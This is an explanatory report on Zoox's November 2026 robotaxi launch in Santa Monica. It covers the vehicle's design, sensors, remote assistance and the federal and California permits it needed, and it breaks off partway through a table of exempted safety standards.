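# Zoox's Robotaxi Launch in Santa Monica, November 2026

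## What a driverless taxi service needs before it can carry anyone

In November 2026 Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, began running its robotaxi in Santa Monica, its first service area in greater Los Angeles. Hall (2026) reported in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* that only Zoox employees, their families and their friends may ride for now. Zoox plans to open a waitlist for the public in 2027.

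A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers on request with no human driver. Most robotaxi companies add sensors and computers to an ordinary car, which keeps its steering wheel and pedals. Zoox's robotaxi is purpose-built, meaning that its engineers designed it from the start without a driver's seat or controls. Up to four passengers sit on two benches that face each other. Nobody on board can take over the driving, so Zoox and its regulators have to decide beforehand what happens when the software cannot handle a situation.

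### The system that drives, and its limits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which permits driverless vehicles to test and operate on the state's roads, adopted new rules in April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together do all the driving. This includes steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, recognising objects and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and using lights and horn. It does not include choosing a destination or scheduling the trip, so a robotaxi service needs both an ADS in each car and a separate dispatch operation that tells each car where to go.

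Every ADS in service today is limited to an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which its makers designed it to drive. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), a manual for police and fire crews, describes the ODD for the two areas in California where the company then operated. The robotaxi could drive day and night, in mist, drizzle and moderate rain, on streets with speed limits of up to 40 mph in Foster City, where Zoox has its headquarters, and 25 mph in San Francisco. The ODD excluded heavy rain, snow, thick fog, flooded roads, and steady or gusting winds above 25 mph.

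The geofence is the mapped boundary inside which the vehicle may drive. People often confuse it with the operational design domain (ODD), which also includes conditions that change by the hour. For example, a street inside the geofence drops out of the ODD when a storm floods it.

While a company is still testing, it usually uses a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and the system, and can take control at once. California's rules define a driver's seat as a position inside the vehicle from which a person can drive. Zoox's robotaxi has no such position, so the company has to test it differently.

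### One ride from request to drop-off

Riders request a car in Zoox's app by picking a suggested place, typing an address or dropping a pin on the map, according to eWeek's *Amazon’s Zoox Robotaxis Hit San Francisco Streets*. Dispatch software matches the request with an available car if both ends of the trip are inside the geofence and conditions are within the ODD. Zoox and Uber also expect to offer the cars to Los Angeles riders through Uber's app by mid-2027, as Los Angeles Business Journal's *Zoox Rolls into L.A. with Robotaxi Test Run* (2026) reported.

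A robotaxi has to stop where its automated driving system can pull in safely and lawfully, which may be some way from the rider's door, and there is no driver to phone about which corner to meet on. The Robot Report noted that Zoox's cars also drop riders near their destinations, and that the service can supply walking directions for the rest of the trip.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) permits companies to carry passengers and charge them, and it runs a pilot programme for driverless passenger service. According to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, one condition of the pilot is that passengers must have a communication link to remote staff throughout the ride, while the automated driving system drives.

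Under the April 2026 rules, which take effect in stages, local emergency officials may close an area around, say, a fire while driverless cars are on the road. They do this by sending companies an electronic message. Companies then have two minutes from that message to direct their cars out of the area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

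If a road crew has coned off the lane ahead and the ADS finds no path that it can classify as safe, it requests remote assistance from a person at a distance, who advises the ADS but does not steer the car. Interiano (2026), writing for the driverless trucking company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likened the role to that of a dispatcher who gives information to a human driver. Zoox calls its version TeleGuidance and the people who provide it tacticians. According to the company's March 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, the tactician receives the car's sensor data and the actions that the ADS plans to take, and may assess the scene or suggest a path. The ADS then works out whether and how it can follow the suggestion safely. Waymo, the robotaxi business of Google's parent company Alphabet, told the senator that the average wait between a request and an answer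 in its service is a matter of seconds.

Remote driving differs from remote advice because the remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates the car in real time over a network link, so any network delay also delays the driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Zoox's worst-case lag is 333 milliseconds, which would be poorly suited to steering. The lag matters less for advice, because the ADS keeps controlling speed and path while it waits, although Markey's staff doubted that such late guidance would help in an emergency.

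In August 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls, gave Zoox a demonstration exemption, which let named vehicles operate but not earn fares. The agency made the same distinction, allowing remote assistance in ordinary service but limiting remote driving to short field operations such as recovering or repositioning a vehicle (NHTSA, 2025).

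How much the assistants matter is disputed. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant. Assistants can evidently cause traffic violations without touching the controls, so the assurance all seven companies gave Markey, that their systems would disregard dangerous advice, deserves less weight than the companies give it. All seven also refused to disclose how often their assistants step in, so outsiders can't judge how much the cars drive themselves. NHTSA was better able to judge this for Zoox, because the demonstration exemption required the company to submit monthly reports of every unplanned input from an assistant.

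When advice is not enough, for example because a sensor fails or the weather moves outside the ODD during a trip, the ADS has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. California defines this as a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In its letter, Zoox gives an automated pull-over as an example and says the car can do this without a connection to the tacticians.

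However, the definition does not require the car to leave the traffic lane, so a car that stops in a lane may meet it and still be a hazard to the people behind. NHTSA gave Zoox five business days to report any car that stood in a travel lane for more than two minutes and could not continue without outside help.

NHTSA required Zoox to keep staff available at all times to go to any stopped vehicle and move it. A robotaxi that cannot move under its own power must be carried away on a truck, preferably a flatbed. The vehicle weighs 2,650 kilograms, and Zoox's manual warns that towing it with its wheels on the road will damage it and may overheat the high-voltage system. Police and firefighters, who would normally speak to the driver, can reach remote staff by telephone or through an audio system in the doors. The DMV's new rules require a company to respond to their calls within 30 seconds.

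### The usual order of a launch

Zoox begins in a new city with a test fleet of ordinary cars fitted with the company's sensors and software, each with a safety driver on board. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) identifies them as converted Toyota Highlander hybrids, which meet all applicable federal safety standards. Staff first drive the cars manually to map the streets, and then the ADS drives while the safety driver supervises. Electrek's *Zoox expands testing operations to Los Angeles* described this as the company's standard procedure when the first few cars arrived around Hollywood in spring 2025. Although traffic rules vary little between cities, roadworks, local events and driving conditions differ, and the company wants to learn them before it adds neighbourhoods.

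Driverless runs come next. A company that converts ordinary cars takes the safety driver out of a vehicle that has already covered the same streets many times. Zoox has to switch from the Highlanders that tested its software to the robotaxi, which has never driven those streets with a safety driver who could take the wheel. Tests in the Highlanders may well reveal weaknesses in the software, but they cannot reveal weaknesses in the robotaxi's own brakes or doors.

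Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, told the news site Axios that the company had to rely more on simulation, analysis and data than on driving a lot of miles. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that Waymo, by contrast, drove millions of supervised miles before it went driverless. Zoox gathers its evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the company's own text published by CleanTechnica, gives the target as "significantly safer than a human driver" within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive.

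California law requires part of this order. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it may apply to deploy commercially. For cars and other light vehicles, the DMV requires 50,000 miles of testing in each phase, along with a safety case.

The first passengers are usually employees, who understand the risks and can report faults directly to the engineers. Zoox carried its own staff on a one-mile loop in Las Vegas in 2023, and it is now carrying employees and their families and friends in Santa Monica. In the same month, it put robotaxis on Atlanta's streets but had not yet opened rides to the public, according to CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come*.

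Invited members of the public ride next, through Zoox Explorers, an early rider programme that gives free rides to people the company picks from a waitlist. Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Launches Robotaxi Rides in San Francisco* (2025) reported that when the San Francisco list opened in November 2025, Zoox said a person's turn would depend on their location and on how many robotaxis had joined the fleet. Joining a waitlist therefore doesn't guarantee a ride by a particular date.

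The last steps are letting anyone in the area request a car and charging fares. Las Vegas is the only city where Zoox has done both. In the summer of 2026, federal regulators cleared the company to charge, and Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) put the start of paid rides in August. Fares tend to come late because they need separate permissions. In California, members of the public may ride in a test vehicle only if they pay no fee and the company receives no compensation, so early rides are free to meet this legal condition as well as to attract riders.

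The stages have no fixed length. In San Francisco, Zoox's test fleet was driving autonomously from 2017, the robotaxi began tests in November 2024, and the first invited riders came a year later. In greater Los Angeles, the first robotaxi rides came about a year and a half after the first test cars. That was faster partly because Zoox had done much of its early software testing in San Francisco and could use the results in Los Angeles.

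### Who decides what

A company that wants to run a robotaxi service in Santa Monica deals with four public bodies, none of which can approve the whole service alone. NHTSA regulates the vehicle. A new car must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) unless the agency exempts it, and a car without driver controls needs an exemption.

The DMV decides whether and how an automated driving system may drive on California's roads. Its April 2026 rules let it limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it. That November, it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV's rules define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if a company keeps operating without restrictions until an investigation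 is complete.

The CPUC's pilot permits let a company carry passengers for free, and its deployment permits let it charge fares. Each requires a corresponding DMV permit, so a company whose DMV permit covers only testing cannot get CPUC permission to charge.

That leaves the city with less say than residents might expect. KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that local officials and ride-hail drivers have urged the CPUC to hand regulation to local leaders. Transport officials in San Diego renewed the call for local control after the freeway ban (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). A city has the most leverage through land, because robotaxis need somewhere to park and charge. In October 2026, Santa Monica's council authorised talks with Zoox about parking up to 150 robotaxis at the Main Library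 and other city facilities for more than $500,000 a year (Hall, 2026, *Santa Monica Moves Forward with Zoox Robotaxi Parking Agreement*).

| Authority | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Vehicle safety standards, exemptions from them, and recalls | Allowed named Zoox vehicles to run without earning fares (August 2025) |
| DMV | Whether, where and in what conditions an ADS may drive on California's roads | Barred Waymo from freeways (November 2026) |
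| CPUC | Whether a company may carry passengers and charge them | Forbids fares under a pilot permit and allows them under a deployment permit |
| City of Santa Monica | Land use, city property and some street matters, such as emergency closures | Authorised talks on parking for up to 150 Zoox robotaxis (October 2026) |

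## 2014 to 2026: how Zoox designed a car with no driver's seat

When Zoox started in 2014, other driverless-car companies generally fitted their equipment to existing car models. Zoox chose to design the car, the software and the taxi service together. Jesse Levinson, its co-founder and chief technology officer, made the case for this approach at a conference in December 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *Amazon’s ride-hailing exec wants to ‘move people around’ in robotaxis*). He argued that carmakers had spent a century choosing shapes and components to suit human drivers, and that removing the driver leaves more space in the cabin and lets friends face each other.

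Zoox also wanted control of the fleet. Zoox (2022) told NHTSA in a letter that it would own and maintain every car, so it could quickly fix a fault across the fleet. Levinson's argument and the letter both came years after the decision, when the company had a finished design to defend, so they are better evidence of what the design offers than of what the founders thought in 2014.

Zoox began testing prototypes in 2018. Aicha Evans, previously Intel's chief strategy officer, became chief executive in January 2019, and on 26 June 2020 Amazon agreed to buy the company for over $1.2 billion, according to Wikipedia. Zoox had no taxi service at the time, and the public did not see its car until that December. Amazon got the prototypes, the driving software and the Highlander test fleet.

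Levinson told Axios that Amazon "would not have bought us if we didn't have the vehicle". Amazon did not respond when Axios asked about his remarks. Morris (2023) wrote in *Amazon’s self-driving taxis hit the road in California* that Amazon had also hoped to cut its delivery costs. By the end of 2025, Zoox was concentrating on passengers, and Amazon was developing automated delivery elsewhere.

### The vehicle

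The robotaxi is about as long as a small city car but heavy for its size. It is 3.63 metres long, 1.77 metres wide and 1.95 metres high. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) gives a maximum loaded weight of 3,000 kilograms, including 350 kilograms for four passengers and their luggage.

The car has no front or back, so it can pull into a space to collect someone and leave in the opposite direction without a three-point turn. The lamps at each end switch between white headlights and red tail lights. All four wheels steer, so the car can shift across its lane while still pointing straight ahead, which a car that steers only with its front wheels cannot do. Zoox's *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025) lists a turning circle of 8.4 metres.

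Each wheel also has its own brake and suspension control. Zoox (2021) claimed in a safety report that this shortens stopping distances, but the report gives no distances to compare with those of other cars.

The doors slide along the body, so they do not swing into a cycle lane. When the car stops on a road, only the doors on the kerb side open.

Facing seats complicate crash protection. Two of the four passengers ride backwards, and the car may reverse its direction of travel during a trip, so every seat has to protect its occupant both ways. An ordinary car's front airbags burst out of the steering wheel and dashboard, and the robotaxi has neither. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) describes the replacements:

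- A horseshoe-shaped airbag drops from the ceiling at each end. It protects passengers in a side crash and gives the frontal airbags a surface to press against.
- A frontal airbag drops from the ceiling in front of each seat.
- A rear airbag behind the headrests keeps debris out of the cabin.
- An airbag in the side of each seat protects the pelvis.
- An airbag inside the seat cushion raises its front edge, so that a forward-facing passenger does not slide under the belt.

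A control unit senses the direction and severity of a crash and selects which airbags to fire. Zoox changed the set of airbags during development. The 2021 version had a separate head airbag for side impacts and no cushion airbag.

The car will not set off until everyone has buckled up. A seat sensor detects the passenger, a buckle switch detects whether the belt is fastened, and an infrared camera checks for a pattern on the belt to detect whether the strap is behind the passenger's back. If the crash-avoidance system activates, a motor tightens the belts for up to 20 seconds and releases them if no crash follows.

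Zoox says the vehicle can reach 75 mph in either direction, though in September 2025 the highest speed limit in any of the service's operational design domains was 45 mph, in Las Vegas. The battery holds 133 kilowatt-hours, according to heise's *Zoox Robotaxis in Operation in San Francisco*, and Zoox expects up to 16 hours of driving per charge.

### What happens when a part fails

The robotaxi has no driver to steer by hand if the power steering fails, so Zoox duplicated the parts needed for a safe stop. Either of the car's two batteries can power either of its two motors. If the steering fails at one end, the wheels at the other end can still steer. Either of two electronic units can control the brakes alone, and a separately controlled parking brake can stop the car if both fail.

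The car has two computers with separate power supplies. Each can coordinate steering and speed, and each checks the other for faults. Software also monitors the sensors. If one degrades, the car can slow down, stop or try to clean it. It can also stop using one of its two driving directions so that it relies less on the faulty sensor.

Zoox says it aims to design its car with no single point of failure. In a 2021 report, it wrote that if one of the car's two high-voltage batteries malfunctioned, the other would keep the car running with no loss of function. According to Zoox's 2025 guide for emergency crews, this applies only to failures that are not critical to safety. After a safety-critical failure in either battery, the car shuts down the whole high-voltage system and relies on two ordinary 12-volt batteries. According to the 2021 report, these supply enough power to pull over, flash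 the hazard lights and open the doors.

Duplication works best against parts that break at random. It helps less against a design error, because both copies contain it.

### The claim of "more than 100 safety innovations"

Since at least 2021, Zoox has advertised the car as having more than 100 safety innovations. Axios' *The robotaxi era will require a rethinking of vehicle safety* (2021) repeated the number when Zoox submitted its safety report to NHTSA, and Zoox used it again in its 2022 letter.

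The safety report defines an innovation as a novel feature intended to prevent crashes or protect people. It describes nine, made up of over 30 smaller features. Zoox promises to discuss four more in later reports, including structures that absorb energy in a collision and a system for detecting emergency vehicles. Readers can therefore check between a tenth and a third of the claim, depending on whether they count the innovations or the smaller features.

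Some of the nine features are new hardware, such as the airbags. Another, "equivalent safety for each rider", is a goal that every seat meet the criteria behind NHTSA's five-star crash ratings. Zoox does the evaluation itself. The braking entry combines anti-lock control at each wheel, which Zoox acknowledges most new cars have, with suspension that adjusts wheel by wheel. The total depends on how finely Zoox divides up its design, and it doesn't show how many crashes or injuries the features prevent.

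### What the sensors detect

Zoox mounts the driving sensors in pods high on the four corners of the car. heise lists 18 cameras, 10 radars and 8 lidars, for a total of 36, while The Next Web's *Zoox redesigns its robotaxi interior ahead of commercial launch* (2026) gives 40, including infrared sensors. The four extra sensors may be the thermal cameras, which heise leaves out.

| Sensor | How it works | What it adds |
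|---|---|---|
| Camera | Records visible light | Colour and fine detail, such as traffic lights, signs and brake lights |
| Lidar | Times the reflections of laser pulses | A live three-dimensional model of the surroundings |
| Radar | Times the reflections of radio waves | Distance and speed of other road users |
| Thermal camera | Records long-wave infrared, which warm objects give off | People and animals in the dark |

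The sensors have different weaknesses. For instance, darkness and glare hamper cameras but not radar, and radar cannot read traffic lights. Zoox's test fleet also uses cameras, lidar and radar (Zoox, 2025).

Microphones are not in the lists of driving sensors that Zoox gave NHTSA in 2022 or that Amazon Science, Amazon's research site, has published. The microphones Zoox does describe are for conversation. For example, a firefighter can use one in the door to talk to remote staff.

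A sensor on the corner of a box-shaped car has an open view of up to 270 degrees because it can see along two sides. Sensor pods at two opposite corners can therefore cover the full circle, and the pods at the other two corners overlap with both. Scale AI's *How Zoox Builds Autonomous Vehicles from the Wheels Up* quotes the company as saying that if one pod fails, the car keeps a complete view and can continue driving. Corner sensors can also see around a building or parked van at a junction sooner, because they reach its edge before the middle of the car does.

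Zoox says its sensors have a range of over 150 metres in all directions. A car travelling at 45 mph covers that distance in about seven and a half seconds.

### From sensor data to a driving decision

The ADS first locates the car on a detailed map, which Zoox calls the Zoox Road Network. The map already contains speed limits, junction layouts and the positions of traffic signals, so the software can focus on what the map cannot contain, such as a van that has just double-parked.

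The perception software then combines the sensor data, classifies each nearby road user as a car, cyclist or pedestrian, and tracks its speed and direction.

Prediction is the hardest step, because the car has to allow for where everyone will be several seconds later. According to Amazon Science, Zoox's software draws the scene from above as an image with the robotaxi in the centre. The image has about 60 layers, compared with three (red, green and blue) in an ordinary colour picture. Some of these layers describe what is in the scene. One might mark a pedestrian with a 1 if they are holding a phone and a 0 if they are not, since people looking at phones tend to behave differently.

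A convolutional neural network, a type of machine-learning model suited to images, then calculates a range of possible paths for each road user and the probability of each. The predictions usually extend about eight seconds ahead, and the software recalculates them every tenth of a second.

Engineers do not need to label the training data for this step by hand, because the test fleet has recorded millions of miles of driving and each recording shows what the cyclist or the van did next. The Highlanders carry nearly the same sensor arrangement as the robotaxi, so what the model learns from one should largely apply to the other.

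A model that predicts each road user separately does not capture how people react to one another. If the robotaxi edges out of a parking space, a driver behind may slow to let it in or speed past. When Amazon Science described the system, Zoox was adding a graph neural network, which passes information between the model's representations of all the road users in the scene. The team was also linking prediction to planning so that the software could estimate how others would respond to each manoeuvre before selecting one.

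The planner uses the predictions to set a path and speed. Control software converts the plan into steering, braking and motor commands. Zoox wrote in 2021 that the car stays within a few centimetres of the planned path, even on bends.

A separate collision checker examines each path before the car follows it. According to Zoox's account on CleanTechnica, the checker uses its own perception and algorithms and can intervene if the path looks unsafe. The Next Web (2026) called this feature "genuinely unusual". The checker should be most useful when the main software misreads good data, for example by failing to notice a cyclist whom the sensors picked up clearly. It would help much less if both systems relied on the same sensors and something blocked them.

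### From Foster City to the production car

The robotaxi began running on public roads in Foster City on 11 February 2023, after the DMV issued a testing permit. Zoox said this was the first time a robotaxi without conventional controls had carried passengers on public roads. It planned to let full-time employees ride between its offices during working hours from that spring. To win approval, Zoox had driven its test fleet more than a million miles with safety drivers. It had also certified in 2022 that the robotaxi met federal safety standards, a claim NHTSA disputed.

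The office shuttle was an easy assignment for a driverless car because the streets were close to headquarters and staff could help if the car got stuck. The rides showed that the vehicle could operate in traffic with nobody able to take over, but they showed little about how it would perform in a busy city centre.

Zoox unveiled the production version on 24 June 2026. Most of the changes are in the cabin. The seats have more padding, and their pale green upholstery makes a forgotten phone easier to spot. Passengers also get larger cupholders, a clearer touchscreen and a charging pad that holds a phone in place. On the outside, Zoox moved the reflectors and put a new speaker and microphone in the door, apparently to upgrade the two-way audio that older cars already had there. The steering, sensors, seating plan and top speed stayed the same.

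Reports disagree about when the new cars entered service. *Zoox unveils production-ready robotaxi for U.S. expansion* (Oitzman, 2026) reported that they did so in late June. Engadget's *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car* reported that they would enter service later in the year, as they came off the production line, and Quartz (2026) reported that they would join the existing fleet before the end of 2026. The later date is more plausible because Zoox announced the design in late June.

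No published account identifies which version runs in Santa Monica. It could be either or both, because Zoox planned to operate the new cars alongside the old ones. Passengers would notice the difference mainly in the seats and screens.

### Purpose-built or adapted

The clearest advantage of Zoox's design is the cabin, which fits four people in a very short car without making anyone squeeze in behind a driver's seat. But Zoox warns that the car may not hold four passengers if one brings a folded wheelchair or a walker, because the device has to go on the floor.

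Rivals can also get some of this benefit while keeping the steering wheel. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* describes a boxy car with a high ceiling, a low step and a removable steering wheel. The Ojai has 23 cameras, lidars and radars, compared with at least 36 on Zoox's car, and costs Waymo roughly $75,000 less than the Jaguar it replaces.

Designing from scratch let Zoox give every seat its own airbags and duplicate the steering and brakes. To test the car against federal standards, it hired many of the laboratories that NHTSA uses. Zoox cannot put a safety driver in the robotaxi, as a rival can in an adapted car. It partly makes up for this by running each new version of its software in the Highlanders, with people monitoring it, before approving it for driverless use. It tests the robotaxi's own hardware on closed courses and by deliberately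 introducing faults.

These methods are reasonable, but experience on the road is a better check on whether they missed anything, and Zoox has far less of it than Waymo. Zoox's robotaxis had driven just over 3 million miles by August 2026, compared with more than 220 million for Waymo's.

A steering wheel also lets staff drive a stranded car away, whereas a stuck Zoox needs a tow if remote assistance fails. Evans called this the worst case (Fortune, 2024). General Motors planned a similar vehicle, the Origin, for its robotaxi company Cruise, but shelved it after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Mary Barra, General Motors' chief executive, said the company preferred to avoid the risk.

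Adapted cars also meet federal rules more easily, because the original carmaker designed them with the controls that the rules require. Zoox's car lacks the brake pedal that one standard requires, and it needed an exemption from parts of eight standards. NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption for two years from 31 July 2026.

The widest gap between Zoox and Waymo is in manufacturing. Waymo buys cars from Jaguar, Geely and Hyundai, which already have factories. Zoox opened its own in Hayward, California, in June 2025. Mathews (2025) reported in *Amazon-owned Zoox just opened a 220,000-square-foot manufacturing facility* that the factory would eventually be able to build more than 10,000 vehicles, and Zoox hopes to reach 10,000 a year. By August 2026 it had built a little over 100 in total, consistent with the 105 driverless cars Zoox counted that July in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report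 26E044* (2026). The company says it can now build up to 100 a week, but its total output so far equals about one week at that rate.

Cost per mile is the hardest part of the argument to test because Zoox has not published a figure. Levinson told Fortune (2025) that the large battery saves money because the car needs less charging, but he also said creating a new kind of transport was more financially compelling than saving passengers "a bit of money".

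Levinson expects Zoox to spend "double-digit billions", which means at least $10 billion. That is $1 million per car if Zoox builds 10,000 cars, and $100,000 per car if it builds 100,000, which would take ten years at the target rate. Assuming each car lasts 300,000 miles, the investment would add about $3.30 to the cost of every mile in the smaller fleet and 33 cents in the larger one, before electricity, cleaning and staff. The design can therefore make commercial sense only if Zoox builds a large number of cars.

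Federal rules may limit how soon it can do that. Zoox applied for a temporary exemption covering no more than 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, a quarter of its yearly goal, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). At 100 cars a week, the Hayward factory would build that many in less than six months.

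## 2022 to 2026: federal permission for a car without driver controls

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and each manufacturer decides whether its own vehicles meet them. In this system, called self-certification, no federal official approves a new car model before it goes on American roads. The manufacturer attaches a label to the car stating that it complies, and does not have to send NHTSA any test results. In the European Union, a public authority must approve a model before carmakers can sell it.

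A manufacturer must take "reasonable care" before it certifies a car. It may run the tests that NHTSA publishes, or rely on other tests, computer simulation, engineering analysis or technical judgement. NHTSA can test the car afterwards, demand an explanation and order a recall if it does not comply. A car whose certification is in doubt can therefore stay on the road while the agency investigates.

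### The 2022 certification and the audit query

Zoox certified its robotaxi on 30 June 2022, after 18 months of testing. It told NHTSA that it had checked 20 standards using the agency's procedures as written, and four more with minor adjustments. For another three, it had to devise its own way of applying the car's controls. Zoox did not publicly identify those three, but braking is a likely candidate because a driver presses a pedal in the ordinary test.

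NHTSA responded on 6 September 2022 with a special order, a legal demand for information. Among other things, it asked how Zoox had decided that a car without a steering wheel complied with the lighting standard, which refers to a turn signal that cancels itself as the steering wheel turns.

The answers on each standard are blacked out in Zoox's public reply from November, but the general argument can still be read. Because the Safety Act defines a safety standard as a minimum for performance, Zoox considered the purpose of each requirement and whether its car achieved it. By this reasoning, mirrors are required so that whoever is driving can see behind the car, and sensors let the automated driving system do that.

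The company also cited occasions when NHTSA had read its own rules flexibly. In 1999 the agency accepted a hybrid car whose engine restarted automatically, although this did not fit the literal wording of a 1968 standard. In 2016 it read a phrase about the brake being "depressed" to include a car that applied the brake itself. In 2020 it said a manufacturer acting in good faith could certify a vehicle even if NHTSA could not run its exact test on it.

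NHTSA held that a car with no human driver still needed certain hand- and foot-operated controls, as well as windscreen wipers and mirrors. Yet it had previously accepted that such a car needed no driver's seat and could omit at least some manual controls. Zoox argued in 2025 that this made the requirements ambiguous, and that NHTSA could resolve the ambiguity by issuing an interpretation. The agency held that Zoox needed an exemption instead.

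Zoox had a reasonable argument about the purpose of the law, but its precedents were weaker than they first appear. NHTSA's 1999 and 2016 letters concerned cars that a person could still drive. The agency's 2020 statement was a general notice about test procedures, and vehicles still had to meet the standard itself. Zoox's interpretation went much further than these precedents, and the company relied on it to certify the car.

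In March 2023, a month after the robotaxi first drove on public roads, NHTSA opened Audit Query 23-001 to examine the certification (Korosec, 2025, *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*). NHTSA inspected the vehicle and found "multiple noncompliances" (Dnistran, 2025, *Amazon's Zoox Taxi Is Clear To Operate Without A Steering Wheel*).

Zoox kept running the cars during the investigation. In December 2024, with the investigation still open, it told the CPUC that the robotaxi "is certified to all applicable" federal standards. Zoox (2025) quoted that statement when it updated its request to the commission the following August. The statement was accurate, because Zoox had issued the certification itself, but it did not mean that NHTSA agreed.

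On 5 June 2025 Zoox asked NHTSA for a demonstration exemption "in order to resolve this matter". It maintained that it had certified the car in good faith, and it expected to keep operating its existing robotaxis while the agency considered the request. NHTSA granted the exemption and closed the investigation on 4 August, and required Zoox to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles met all the standards. Neither side formally gave up its reading of the rules, but NHTSA's prevailed in practice because Zoox now needed an exemption to operate.

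### The demonstration exemption of August 2025

The Safety Act allows NHTSA to exempt vehicles for particular purposes, including demonstrations. Until 2025 the agency used this power for imports, exempting 347 vehicles with automated driving systems between 2016 and 2024 for 295 projects in 31 states. It opened the programme to American-built vehicles in April 2025, and Zoox received the first such exemption.

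The exemption covered 64 vehicles, according to Dnistran, and Zoox could initially run no more than 50 at a time. To run more, it had to submit reports and safety metrics for a full month of operation, then meet with NHTSA and reasonably consider its feedback. Any other car, even of the same model, needed separate permission.

NHTSA's ban on fares also covered income from subscriptions and delivery charges. Zoox had offered not to collect fares through its app, but noted that the law does not expressly forbid commercial activity under this kind of exemption. Passengers had to be at least eight years old, and those under 18 needed an adult with them. Before members of the public boarded, Zoox had to tell them that the car was part of a demonstration and exempt from some federal standards.

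The cars could use only the roads that Zoox had listed in an appendix, which NHTSA withheld from the public as confidential business information. The posted speed limit on those roads could be no higher than 40 mph in Foster City, 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph in Clark County, the part of Nevada that includes Las Vegas. Los Angeles was not on the list, and Zoox had not mentioned it in its request, which named Austin and Miami as later destinations. Zoox needed NHTSA's agreement before changing its routes and had to allow at least 45 days for an answer.

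The weather limits NHTSA attached to its permission largely matched those Zoox's engineers had set for the software in its operational design domain (ODD). NHTSA also barred driving in heavy smoke, on icy roads, and on roads hidden under sand, gravel or heavy leaf cover. A car could briefly leave its route or exceed these limits if it had to do so to react safely to a sudden emergency.

Zoox had to report crashes and injuries to NHTSA within one business day and other risky events within five. Those other events included traffic citations, unexpected lane departures and stranded cars that staff had to recover from a travel lane. Through this programme, NHTSA learned that a robotaxi had driven into thick smoke at a fire in June 2026, which led to a recall the following month.

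The monthly reports covered smaller problems. They had to list:

- system failures and unplanned disengagements of the ADS
- attempts to reach a minimal risk condition
- losses of contact with the operations centre lasting more than 15 seconds
- braking or acceleration harder than 0.5 g, a change in speed of about 11 mph every second, or a lower threshold if 95% of the maximum braking capability was less than that.

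Zoox had to keep video of each event for at least four months. It also had to report how far every vehicle had driven, which let the agency judge figures such as the number of hard stops against the mileage.

The permission expired on 4 August 2026, and NHTSA could suspend or revoke it earlier. Afterwards, Zoox had to show NHTSA that it had exported each vehicle, destroyed it or taken it off public roads. Zoox needed a different permission to run a lasting business.

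### From application to grant

Zoox applied for that permission on 22 August 2025, 18 days after it received the demonstration exemption. Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations lets a manufacturer ask to sell or commercially deploy a limited number of vehicles that do not meet every standard. NHTSA's *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025) announced the application on 25 September.

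The agency then asked Zoox for more information about the vehicle, the ADS and how the service would operate. Zoox answered in January 2026. On 11 March, NHTSA invited the public to comment on the application and on the conditions it should attach to any exemption. The comment period closed on 10 April, with 120 comments recorded in the Federal Register.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours more flexible transport regulation, supported exemptions. It argued that the standards were written for vehicles with a human in control, and that exempted vehicles would produce real-world data. MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, also commented, as did the transport unions of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, in the Transportation Trades Department's *Zoox Petition for Exemption TTD Comments* (2026). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group,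 criticised the application for lacking evidence.

NHTSA announced its approval on 30 July 2026, and the exemption took effect the next day. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson, described it as the first Part 555 exemption for a passenger-carrying vehicle with an ADS and no manual controls. NHTSA's earlier exemption, *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle*, covered a delivery vehicle that carried nobody, so the agency had not had to consider passenger protection.

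### The eight standards

NHTSA exempted the robotaxi from parts of eight standards. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* lists the main features and requirements the agency waived. Zoox's application is public only in redacted form, so the last column of the table relies mostly on the company's other descriptions of the car.

| Standard | What it requires | What Zoox does instead |
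|---|---|---|
| No. 103, windshield defrosting and defogging | A system that clears ice and mist from the windscreen | The ADS uses sensors outside the cabin and does not look through the windscreen |
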